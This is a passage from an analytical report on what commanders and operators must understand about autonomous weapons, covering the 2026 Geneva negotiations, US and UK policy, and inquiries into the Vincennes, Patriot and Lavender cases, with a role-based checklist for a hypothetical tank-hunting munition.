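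This is a good argument for including all four terms somewhere, though by Pakistan's own account traceability and explainability are mainly useful after the strike. In den Bosch used them in the same way. When Türkiye said it was unsettled which individual is responsible if no human carried out the targeting steps, he replied that this difficulty was why the draft contained such terms.

Russia objected that the concepts were unclear and that nobody had explained how states would apply them. It offered to help define them, but said that it would have trouble agreeing to text that only mentioned them. Russia had a point, because delegations that wanted some form of the wording understood it differently. Pakistan treated traceability as a means of holding individuals accountable. At a later session, according to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom said that the term generally means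 being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's outputs, and has nothing to do with tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. The UK therefore thought "explainable" could cover both terms. It also wanted the outputs to be explainable to the people making decisions about developing and using the system.

On 3 September, however, a speaker from Nottingham University read out a one-sentence definition of each term, which the United Nations transcript records. The speaker defined reliability, for example, as the probability that the weapon and its anticipated effects function correctly, and traceability as the recording, retention and reconstruction of inputs, outputs and behaviour. A state that objected only to the lack of definitions could have started from these.

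The definitions would still have left open how predictable a weapon must be. Türkiye pointed out that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for learning systems, and that the draft, read literally, could require a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system. In den Bosch had removed the word "adequately" because it was ambiguous, and Türkiye, Australia and Singapore wanted it or similar wording restored. Their request was sensible, since the law of armed conflict does not demand certainty. "Adequately" makes clear that there is a threshold short of perfection, though it does not specify that threshold. Ukraine, then at war, supported keeping predictability and reliability in the paragraph, which it described as common sense because any responsible user would want both.

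The US delegate objected on legal grounds to any abstract requirement to understand the weapon, saying that no such norm exists in IHL. The delegate also said that the subparagraph containing the four terms raised serious concerns. The US proposed replacing the paragraph with a single sentence, under which states should, as appropriate, test the weapon to assess its reliability, and so ensure that its capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects can be understood and that it can be used in compliance with the rules on attack. Of the four terms, this version kept only reliability. It left out training because other paragraphs already dealt with it. The US also opposed a separate prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, which it regarded as unclear and already covered by existing law. The ICRC had singled out that prohibition as one that must stay.

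The US was right that no treaty contains a free-standing duty to understand a weapon, but much of that duty follows from the rules on attack. The US comes close to conceding this in its own sentence, which ties understanding to those rules and so usefully shows what the understanding is for. But the sentence is weak on testing, because it covers only reliability and leaves out predictability.

Delegations also disagreed about what counts as a good test. In den Bosch had limited the wording to simulations so that nobody could read it as permission to test weapons on a battlefield, and he dropped "realistic" because delegations could not say what a realistic simulation was. Australia and Mexico wanted the word restored. Ukraine said that simulations must reproduce the actual circumstances of use, while the United Kingdom doubted that simulations were necessary in every case. Without a realism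 requirement, a state could test the tank hunters in a simulated desert and then send them to a district full of farms.

### What survived in September 2026

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September, the day before the deadline. It dropped the term "explainable", a removal that Chile and Stop Killer Robots both regretted, but kept the other three terms. It also made a small change to the main requirement, so that states had to ensure that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and effects could be understood, rather than that people understood them. In den Bosch explained that an understanding is difficult to ensure, according to the United Nations transcript of that morning.

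He was right about the difficulty, but changing "are understood" to "can be understood" matters because the requirement then applies to the weapon and its documents rather than to what somebody knows. If the manual for the tank hunters clearly explains that the recogniser confuses harvesters with tanks, the weapon can be understood even if nobody in the unit has opened it. The duty to make sure the commander has read and understood the manual then has to come from the training provisions or the state's own orders.

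The Group adopted its report the following day, formally 4 September. Delegates had agreed to stop the clock, and according to Human Rights Watch the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It says that references to design and development and to ethical considerations were also removed, and that the scope was narrowed from international law in general to IHL. It also says that Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria complained, without naming anyone, that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

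The loss of "design" matters because designers largely determine what anyone can learn about a weapon. They decide what it records and what appears on the operator's screen. If the tank hunters store no images of the vehicles they strike, investigators can't recover any, however well trained they are.

When he presented the report the following week, in den Bosch said it contained a broad range of measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. These are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapon "in different circumstances can be understood", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He also listed a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on responsibility and accountability. Neither his summary nor the account by Human Rights Watch gives the final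 wording on testing, training or interfaces. The December draft is the best guide to what the Group intended on those points, but the wording it adopted may differ.

The adopted text is clearer about which weapons it covers. Paragraph 25, quoted in Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), resembles the ICRC's definition but applies to a combination of weapons and technological components that is capable of killing in this way. The United Nations transcript records in den Bosch explaining, before the adoption, how the Group understood this. A group of targets that personnel have themselves identified, such as a particular enemy formation, is a specific group. If they have chosen only a category and the weapon determines which objects in it to engage, the weapon is still covered. The commander who sends the munitions after "tanks" inside a boundary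 is therefore using the kind of weapon the Group meant.

Sari sees a difficulty in understanding the system, because what counts as the weapon may not be fixed in advance. The components need only operate together, so the system may be a network in which one sensor finds a target, another node confirms it and a third strikes, and the nodes may change with the circumstances. An operator trained on the munition might still know nothing about the drone that supplied the target data for a particular strike.

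### What the text obliges states to do

The elements are not a treaty. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that they create no new legal obligations, and that "must" reflects only duties a state already has. It also stated for the record that nothing in the report should be read as requiring anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.

This is a serious limit for states that buy their weapons abroad. They have to know what data the recogniser was trained on, or at least how it was tested, and the Geneva text does not help them get this information from the manufacturer. Their best opportunity to get it is during the purchase. According to UNODA's published description of an event during the March session, SIPRI made the general point that states specify requirements for human-machine interaction and carry out legal reviews during procurement. If a state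 buying a tank-hunting weapon wants to see how it performed in tests on harvesters, it should require those results in the contract.

The next step is the Seventh Review Conference of the CCW in November 2026. The Group recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how work should continue. Human Rights Watch counts 76 states in favour of negotiating a legally binding instrument. Seventy of them are parties to the CCW, a majority of its members, but a majority is not enough under the consensus rule. Austria wants a mandate to negotiate and says that another round of discussion will not settle the open questions. Russia also wants the Group to continue, but as a forum for discussion. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and would let each state choose its own forms of human control.

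### What armed forces require of their own personnel

For now, the most specific duties to understand these weapons come from national policies and from promises among allies. The provisions described here are from the US Directive of January 2023, the British publication of November 2024, the Political Declaration of November 2023 and the NATO principles of 2021. Governments can reissue policies quickly, so anyone applying one should check for a later edition.

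Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the main American policy on autonomous weapons. It requires these weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials review a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. Before fielding, they must find that adequate training and doctrine exist, and that operators and commanders use them to understand how the weapon's autonomy functions, and what it can and cannot do, in realistic operational conditions. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adaptive adversary.

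This is very close to what the United States opposed in Geneva, where its delegate objected to an abstract duty to understand the weapon. Yet the Pentagon will not normally field an autonomous weapon unless its commanders and operators have the means to understand it. The two positions are compatible, because an armed force may think a practice wise and still not want foreign governments or courts to treat it as law, particularly if it wants to keep the power to make exceptions. The Directive exempts some operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks from the senior review, and it lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the review for urgent military need.

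Congress has tightened its oversight of those exceptions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the Secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the Directive within 30 days and explain it, and must report each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year added a requirement to give notice of any waiver, so legislators still treated the Directive as the governing policy when they passed it. Notification makes it harder to field a poorly understood weapon without anyone outside the department knowing, though it doesn't prevent a waiver.

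JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, sets the British rules for all of the Ministry of Defence's AI, including weapons. It puts into practice principles that the Ministry published in 2022. The "understanding" principle requires the relevant individuals to appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and designers to build in the means for them to do so. The 2022 statement explains that the level of understanding depends on the person's role. Some people need to know only a system's general strengths and limits, while others must know where it should not be used and how it can fail. The Ministry also accepts that some machine learning is hard to explain fully, provided that it can audit the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy those who are accountable. This standard is more practical than explainability alone, because it lets a commander rely on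 a record of outputs when the network itself is hard to explain. However, "appropriately" is vague, so somebody in the Ministry has to decide what each role requires.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the Declaration, which is explicitly not legally binding, states should train anyone who uses military AI or approves its use to understand the system's capabilities and limitations well enough to make judgements that fit the context, and to be less prone to automation bias. NATO's six principles of responsible use include "explainability and traceability" and "reliability", so the alliance had adopted three of the four disputed terms five years before they were removed from the Geneva text. But NATO applies these terms to AI applications, and it says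 the applications should be appropriately understandable without specifying to whom.

| Text | Who must understand | What they must understand | Does it bind? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva elements (2026) | Not specified in the general requirement, as the chair summarised it | Use and anticipated effects in different circumstances | No, beyond duties that states already have | Each state |
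| Directive 3000.09 (US) | Commanders and operators | How the autonomy functions, its capabilities and its limitations | Yes, within the department, with exemptions and waivers | Senior officials before development and fielding; Congress receives notifications |
| JSP 936 (UK) | Relevant individuals, according to role | The system and its outputs, to an appropriate level | Yes, within the Ministry of Defence | Responsible AI Senior Officers in the Ministry's main organisations |
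| Political Declaration (2023) | Personnel who use military AI or approve its use | Capabilities and limitations, in context | No | Each endorsing state |
| NATO principles (2021) | Not specified | AI applications should be understandable and transparent | Political commitment | NATO or national procedures |

None of these texts sets a standard by which an examiner could tell whether a particular commander understands enough. The American and British rules come closest because they give named officials the power to refuse to let a weapon go forward. But an official in the capital who approves the tank hunters can confirm only that a training course exists, and perhaps that it is good, not that the commander who launches them two years later remembers what the course taught about harvesters.

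Deveraux (2026) finds a related gap in the American rules. He argues that the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, lacks policy on employment, meaning how people should use these weapons on missions once they have them. He proposes building that policy around certification, authority, restrictions and accountability, and applies this scheme to missions such as terrain denial, in which weapons keep an enemy out of an area. The tank hunters could do this, but someone would have to decide which rank may launch them, for how long and over what kind of countryside, and who answers for the result. The Directive requires the people who authorise or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and within the law, but that requirement does not settle whether a captain drawing the area's boundary may include a village.

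## How crews have misread automated weapons: Aegis, Patriot and later cases

Crews have used weapons with automatic modes for decades, and official inquiries into their worst mistakes record what they understood at the time. The best documented mistakes involve two American air-defence systems. Aegis links a warship's radar, computers and missiles, and Patriot is the US Army's ground-based missile system. Both can engage targets automatically in some modes, but in the two cases with the fullest records, people decided to fire. These cases show how crews interpret information from an automated system, which is only part of what the user of an autonomous weapon has to understand.

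### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing some 290 people. Investigators led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes for the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

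The tapes show an airliner on an ordinary climb. It was at about 7,000 feet when 29 nautical miles from the ship, and at 12,950 feet, flying at 385 knots, when the ship launched its first missile. Its transponder gave only a Mode III code, the kind that civilian aircraft use. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them and gaining speed. That evening, they reported that it had been at 7,800 feet and descending, at a speed of 445 knots.

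The crew believed the airliner was an F-14 because of the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query and reads the code in the reply. The operator who supervised identification selected the airliner on his console as it took off, and his display briefly showed a military code that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s. But the equipment read replies only from a set distance, which the operator had to change by hand as the selected aircraft moved. He left it unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment kept reading replies from around the airport as the airliner flew on. Fogarty concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the weather that day was carrying signals unusually far.

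This is the clearest failure of functional understanding in the case. Anyone who remembered how the setting worked would have had reason to doubt the code. The main Aegis computer, which attaches each code to a particular aircraft, never recorded a military code for the airliner. The inquiry did not determine whether the operator didn't know about the setting or forgot it under pressure. To address both possibilities, Fogarty asked the Navy to review its operator training on the equipment and to find a way to make the setting follow the selected aircraft.

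The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so operators read it from a small text display on their consoles. In the last half minute or so before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began calling out over the internal circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own display should have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the display in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he testified. The captain had known of a possible air threat for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time on the gunboats.

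Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced of a story unconsciously distort the evidence to fit it. Fogarty also considered the simpler possibilities that the petty officer might have been calling out the range, which was falling, while his listeners took it for altitude, or that he might have confused the two figures on his display. Neither mistake would have much to do with knowing how Aegis works. The figure of 7,800 feet was the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. At least one operator sincerely remembered it as a reading from before the launch, so the crew's testimony is weak evidence of what they saw at the time.

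### The two track numbers

Another explanation is that the captain used an outdated track number, the label that the system assigns to an aircraft. Vincennes first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the system then adopted the number 4131. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, says that the captain asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. The answer was correct, but by then 4474 belonged to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier.

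Some of Fogarty's evidence fits this account. In his timeline, an operator on Vincennes called up track 4474 within about two minutes of the launch and found an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The crew reported almost the same speed, 445 knots, for the airliner, which never flew that fast before the missiles hit it. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up on the data link between ships, but he found only that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That finding does not settle whether somebody looked up the old number.

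Cox's explanation can't account for the petty officer's reports of a descent in the last half minute, however, because track 4474 had disappeared from the ship's system by then, 40 seconds after the operator called it up. The explanation may account for why the crew thought the aircraft was speeding up, and perhaps for why some of them were ready to believe that it was diving. If Cox is right, the captain needed to know that a track number could move from one aircraft to another while he was using it, a fact that is easy to teach but that few people would think to ask about.

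### What the inquiry blamed

Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy, and put part of the responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly over a battle. He also found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Aegis's altitude data were correct, but the crew believed one another instead, so automation bias is a poor description of most of this case.

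The senior officers who reviewed the report disagreed about how much the errors mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been decisive, and he censured the air-defence adviser for not checking it. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive. He argued that even without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. The Secretary of Defense withdrew the censure.

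If Crowe was right, a crew that understood its equipment perfectly might still have killed the passengers. But Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was also tracking the airliner, and its operators saw it climbing. Two of them recognised it as a regular passenger flight, and their captain decided that it was no threat. He based this partly on the fact that the aircraft was not approaching his own ship, so his decision does not show what he would have done aboard Vincennes. According to Cox, he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Aegis cruiser had better information than he did. His trust in another ship's equipment looks more like over-reliance on automation than anything that happened on Vincennes.

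The crew also misread information about civilian air traffic. They were suspicious because the aircraft was three or four miles off the centre of its air corridor, but the corridor was 20 miles wide and their screen showed it as a single line. They had the airline timetable, but a sailor missed the flight in it, partly because the flight left 27 minutes late. Cox adds that a change of time zone and the darkness of the room also contributed.

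This record is unusually detailed, but the inquiry that produced it was not independent, because Fogarty was a senior officer of the command running the operation. Cox says that the public version of the report at first omitted that Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, and that some other captains blamed her commander's aggressiveness. An inquiry that concentrates on seven minutes in the ship's combat information center will tend to explain the event by what happened there.

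### Patriot and the Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at it. The Patriot crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

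The software had applied its criteria correctly. The criteria were very broad because its programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, and a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. In the terms used for autonomous weapons, the aircraft matched the target profile, but the profile was a poor description of what anyone wanted to hit. The crew took the symbol to mean a missile. A crew that knew how broad the profile was would have taken it to mean "something coming down fast towards us that has not identified itself".

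The Patriot crew also read too much into the missing reply, thinking that a friendly aircraft would have answered. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The pilot and navigator therefore thought they were identifying themselves. The battery could send encrypted queries, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

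The board said Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but had not concentrated on the threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. In its view, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited. It would have helped crews to know this, although waiting may kill them if the missile is real. The Register (2004) reported a description of the troops as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology. The board called them fully trained, which is more worrying because more of the same training would not have helped.

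The board did not say how much each factor had contributed. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented its findings to Parliament, said that the shootdown had no single cause. A working transponder would have prevented it no matter how little the crew understood. Better understanding might also have prevented it despite the transponder fault, but that is harder to show.

### The F/A-18 and the Defense Science Board

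About ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Less is publicly known about this case than about the Tornado. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers brought to "ready", meaning only that they should be prepared to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this is accurate, it is the closest of these cases to a true autonomous engagement, and the error was a misunderstanding of what the order would do in automatic mode.

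The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns and a third incident in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that the pilot took for an enemy system. Its full report is classified. According to the public summary, there was often too little data to establish the exact causes, but the board identified some shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. The air-defence systems shared much less information than people assumed. Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and its operators were "trained to trust the system's software", an approach that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war.

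This was a poor match because real missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If, for illustration, the software had mistaken one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have given about four false warnings alongside nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been wrong. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, fewer than one warning in 200 would have been wrong at the same error rate. A crew that knew the exact error rate could still trust the warnings far too much if nobody told them how rare real missiles were.

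Trusting the system also had benefits. The Board counted eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and called Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". A crew that questioned every warning might have let some of those missiles through. The Board recommended more operator involvement and control, which it said would require changes to the software and displays as well as training.

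John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, worked on the Army's own response. CNAS (2017), which published his account, attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that the Army had automated Patriot's functions without thinking enough about what was left for the crew to do, and that crews had come to trust the automation uncritically. In his view, supervising an automated system is a demanding job, and people do it badly if they watch an uneventful screen for hours and then have a minute to overrule the system. Hawley was an insider who had argued for changes, so his account is partly advocacy, but the British board and the Defense Science Board had already said that crews learned to trust the system.

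### Comparing the Army with the Navy

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compare the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They argue that organisations can use similar technology very differently, and that doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into a whole service. In their account, the Army tended to trust Patriot's automation and let it act, while the Navy kept Aegis crews more closely involved in deciding how and when to use the system's automatic functions.

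The contrast between Patriot and Aegis crews suggests that operators can learn over-trust from their institutions. The Patriot crew in Kuwait did what their service had taught them. But a comparison of two communities cannot isolate the effect of training. Patriot crews expect ballistic missiles, which leave very little time, and a battery may be alone with poor communications. A cruiser has a larger team and a more senior officer in charge. The Navy also had its own Aegis disaster in 1988, so its later habits may owe as much to that experience as to any better philosophy.

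The Navy's approach has not prevented mistakes either. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the aircraft for an incoming missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. In an investigation released a year later, the Navy judged that the decision to fire was wrong. It also criticised how little the cruiser had trained with the rest of its carrier group and the failure of people in the operations room to challenge the captain's understanding of the situation. Some of this closely resembles what happened in 1988. The case suggests that an air-defence crew has to know what nearby friendly aircraft are doing as well as how its own console works.

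*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls brittleness and opacity "upstream design problems, not operator problems", and says that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. The cases partly support this. Designers decided that the IFF setting on Vincennes would not follow the selected aircraft and that the large screens would not show altitude, and programmers chose the broad missile profile for Patriot. Such designs should be fixed, but a software change may take years. An armed force can tell its crews about a weakness on the day it finds one, and should not wait for the fix.

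### Lavender and the use of a known error rate

The reports about Lavender, an AI system, describe a different failure. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli military had used Lavender to list suspected militants in Gaza. At its peak, the list held as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that a sample check had found the system wrong in about 10 per cent of cases, yet that some of the officers spent only about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

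The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts are detailed, but outsiders cannot easily verify them.

Even by +972 Magazine's account, Lavender was decision support, not an autonomous weapon. It produced recommendations, and people decided whom to attack and launched the strikes. It matters here because the officers apparently knew how often their system was wrong, which the Patriot crew did not. If that error rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it wrongly, and checking that a target was a man would have caught very few of those errors. Knowing a system's error rate protects people only if its users have a check that can find the errors and enough time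 to carry it out.

### How far the cases generalise

Drawing on cases like these, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), a study of air-defence systems, that decades of automation have already eroded human control over specific decisions to fire. A person remains in the loop but often lacks a working understanding of how the system selects targets, enough awareness of the situation, or the time and ability to question its proposals. Bode and Watts add that by operating such systems for so long without much objection, states have made this reduced role seem normal and acceptable, which could lower the standard of human control for newer weapons.

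The Tornado case fits this description well. The crew had a say in the decision to fire, but their training, their equipment and the one-minute limit gave them little on which to base a judgment. The Vincennes case fits less well, because the captain held his fire at 20 miles, the range at which he had said he would engage, and the system was giving his crew the correct altitude. There is also some evidence against the claim about norms. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control, so at least one official body treated the crews' reduced role as a fault to correct.

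The evidence also calls for caution, because shootdowns are rare and inquiries look closely at crews only after something has gone badly wrong. Nobody has a comparable record of the crews who misunderstood their system and were lucky, or of those who understood it and held their fire. Fogarty's report does describe one mistake that did not end in a shootdown. In June 1988 the frigate USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged an aircraft landing at Dubai. A British Airways flight answered and turned as the ship directed, which brought it dangerously close to another airliner. The report includes the incident mainly because Dubai's air traffic controllers complained. Without knowing how many other mistakes went unrecorded, researchers cannot say how often poor understanding leads to a false engagement.

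Every case also involved problems besides poor understanding. The Vincennes crew were frightened and under fire, with equipment falling off the desks as the ship turned. The Tornado's transponder had failed. Inquiries can't test what a better-informed crew would have done in the same conditions, so we can't tell from these cases how many lives better understanding alone would have saved. The cases are better evidence of what people fail to know, such as which aircraft a code came from or how many objects besides missiles would fit the criteria for a missile.

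An air-defence crew may have a minute to save itself, while the commander using the tank-hunting munitions could have hours to ask what else in the district resembles a tank, and is probably in no danger from waiting. That should make mistakes like the one aboard the Vincennes less likely. But the commander, unlike an air-defence crew, receives no warning about a particular object and so has no chance to doubt it.

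## Deciding what commanders, operators and legal advisers each need to know

No one person is likely to know everything that matters about the tank hunters. The technician who loaded the software knows which version is on the munitions, but the commander probably doesn't. Rules such as JSP 936 don't specify what each role needs to know, so somebody has to write that down. A list of questions each person must be able to answer is easier to apply than a rule that "the operator must understand the system's limitations".

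### Writing the requirement as questions

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses a starting list of purpose, process and performance from the researchers Lee and See. The operator should know what the designer intended the system to do, whether its algorithm suits the task, and how reliable it is, including the terrain where it does badly. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research group, describes a longer list by the researcher Lyons, which adds how the system senses its surroundings. Lyons gives the example of a robot that combines satellite images with data from ground sensors. If the enemy has tampered with the ground sensors, an operator who knows that the robot relies on them can take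 over.

For a weapon, the list also has to cover lost communications, how to stop it, and what has changed since the last test. The commander, operator, legal adviser and maintainer need different answers on each subject. The legal adviser is a military lawyer who advises on whether an attack is lawful, and the maintainer services the weapon and loads its software.

| Subject | Commander | Operator | Legal adviser | Maintainer |
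|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target profile | What in this area could match it, and how many are there? | What does a match look like on the screen, and what else looks the same? | Could anything that matches be civilian, or stop being a lawful target during the flight? | Is this the profile that the commander approved? |
| Tested conditions | How does this attack differ from the trials? | Have the weather or traffic changed since the commander decided? | What conditions did the weapons review set, and does the attack meet them? | Has a repair or a new camera taken the munition outside the tested conditions? |
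| Known failures | Which of them could kill civilians here, and what limits the harm? | What are the signs that one is developing? | Is the attack lawful if the known error rate holds? | Which faults give no warning? |
| Lost communications | What will the munitions do without a link, and for how long? | How can I tell that the link has gone? | Can anyone still cancel the attack? | Have I checked the link and the setting for losing it? |
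| Stopping the weapon | Who may order a stop, and on what grounds? | How do I stop one munition, or all of them, and how long does it take? | Does the plan leave time to act on a warning? | When did somebody last test the stop command? |
| Changes since the last test | Do the trials I am relying on still describe this weapon? | Does it behave differently from the one I trained on? | Does the change call for a new review? | What changed, when, and who tested it? |

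Most of these questions follow from an attacker's duties. The question about faults that give no warning comes from the Tornado shot down in 2003, whose crew had no sign that their transponder had failed.

The requirement should also specify who tells whom. The maintainer may be the only person who knows that an update arrived last week, and the legal adviser may be the only one who realises that it calls for a new review, but only the commander can postpone the attack. In a small drone team, where one person plans the attack, flies the munition and updates it, that person needs the knowledge in three of the four columns and a way to reach a lawyer.

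### The commander's entry on what resembles a tank

Suppose the trial report for the tank hunters shows that the recogniser classified 2 of 200 lorries and 12 of 80 tractors towing covered machinery as tanks. Nobody tested it on combine harvesters. A weak entry would read: "The commander is aware that the recogniser may confuse some agricultural vehicles with tanks." A commander could truthfully sign that without knowing the error rates or that combine harvesters were untested, and could then launch the weapons into an area where a harvest is under way.

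A better entry would require the commander, before approving the attack, to state which vehicles in the area the recogniser has mistaken for tanks and how often, and which ones nobody has tested it on. The commander would also have to explain what will keep the munitions away from both groups.

For tonight's attack, scouts report about 20 tractors towing covered machinery. If the 15 per cent error rate from the trial holds and the munitions scan each vehicle once, the commander should expect three strikes on tractors. Scouts have also counted eight harvesters working under lights. The commander has no error rate for harvesters, so the cautious assumption is that the munitions will strike all eight. The commander could redraw the boundary to leave out the fields, or wait until scouts confirm that the farmers have gone home.

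The other three people need corresponding entries. The operator has to recognise a covered trailer on the screen and know how to call off the munition. The legal adviser has to judge whether the attack would be lawful with those tractors inside the boundary. The maintainer has to confirm that the munitions carry the software version in the trial report, because otherwise the 15 per cent figure would apply to a different recogniser.

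"Nobody knows" is an acceptable answer to some of these questions, and it is the correct answer for harvesters. The entry should then include what to do about it, such as keeping the munitions away from harvesters until somebody has tested them. It should also have an expiry date, because a scouts' list of local vehicles from April will be wrong by August.

### Three depths of knowledge

A person can understand the recogniser at three depths:

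- **Behaviour:** knowing what it does, for example that it mistakes 12 in 80 tractors with covered trailers for tanks.
- **Mechanism in outline:** knowing roughly how it does this, for example that it goes mainly by the vehicle's outline.
- **A single output:** being able to explain why it classified one particular tractor as a tank at 2.14 this morning.

Each depth of understanding needs different evidence. Trials show how the weapon behaves. Understanding in outline how it works requires analysis by the developers, and explaining a single output requires a stored image and a method for working out what influenced the network. Someone can also have one depth of understanding without another. An engineer might explain one classification in detail without knowing the error rate, and an experienced operator might predict the weapon's behaviour well without being able to explain any of it.

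Research programmes have made similar divisions. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022), a paper for the Observer Research Foundation in India, describes work on explainable AI that the Swedish Defence Research Agency began in 2020. The work aimed to help military users form mental models, specialists learn from the system's hidden tactics, and developers find flaws before anyone used it. A mental model is a working picture of how a system behaves, which people use to predict what it will do.

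### Whether users need explanations

The philosopher Nathan Wood argues that explanations of a system's outputs mainly help designers and the engineers who investigate its mistakes. He thinks predictability matters far more to people using a weapon in battle. The incorrect IFF setting aboard the Vincennes supports his view, because the crew needed to know what the setting did, not how the engineers had built it.

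An unsupervised weapon has no operator to read its explanations during an attack. Explanations prepared in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and kind of light in which the weapon might encounter an object. Wood expects such a list to be either too long to use or too short to cover what happens. If an operator does supervise the weapon, a bad explanation can be worse than none. Wood cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which two heatmaps of the same dog photograph were supposed to show which parts a neural network had treated as evidence for a Siberian husky and which for a transverse flute. The two maps looked remarkably similar, but someone who saw only the husky map would probably have found it reassuring.

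Wood also worries that officials will treat explainability as a formality, and that armed forces will assume anyone with general training can operate any explainable system. He would prefer operators to train with a particular system, as a handler trains with a combat dog. An animal psychologist may know why dogs behave as they do and still predict a particular dog's behavior less well than its handler. Wood says he can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, and he doubts that a stranger could do so from a written description.

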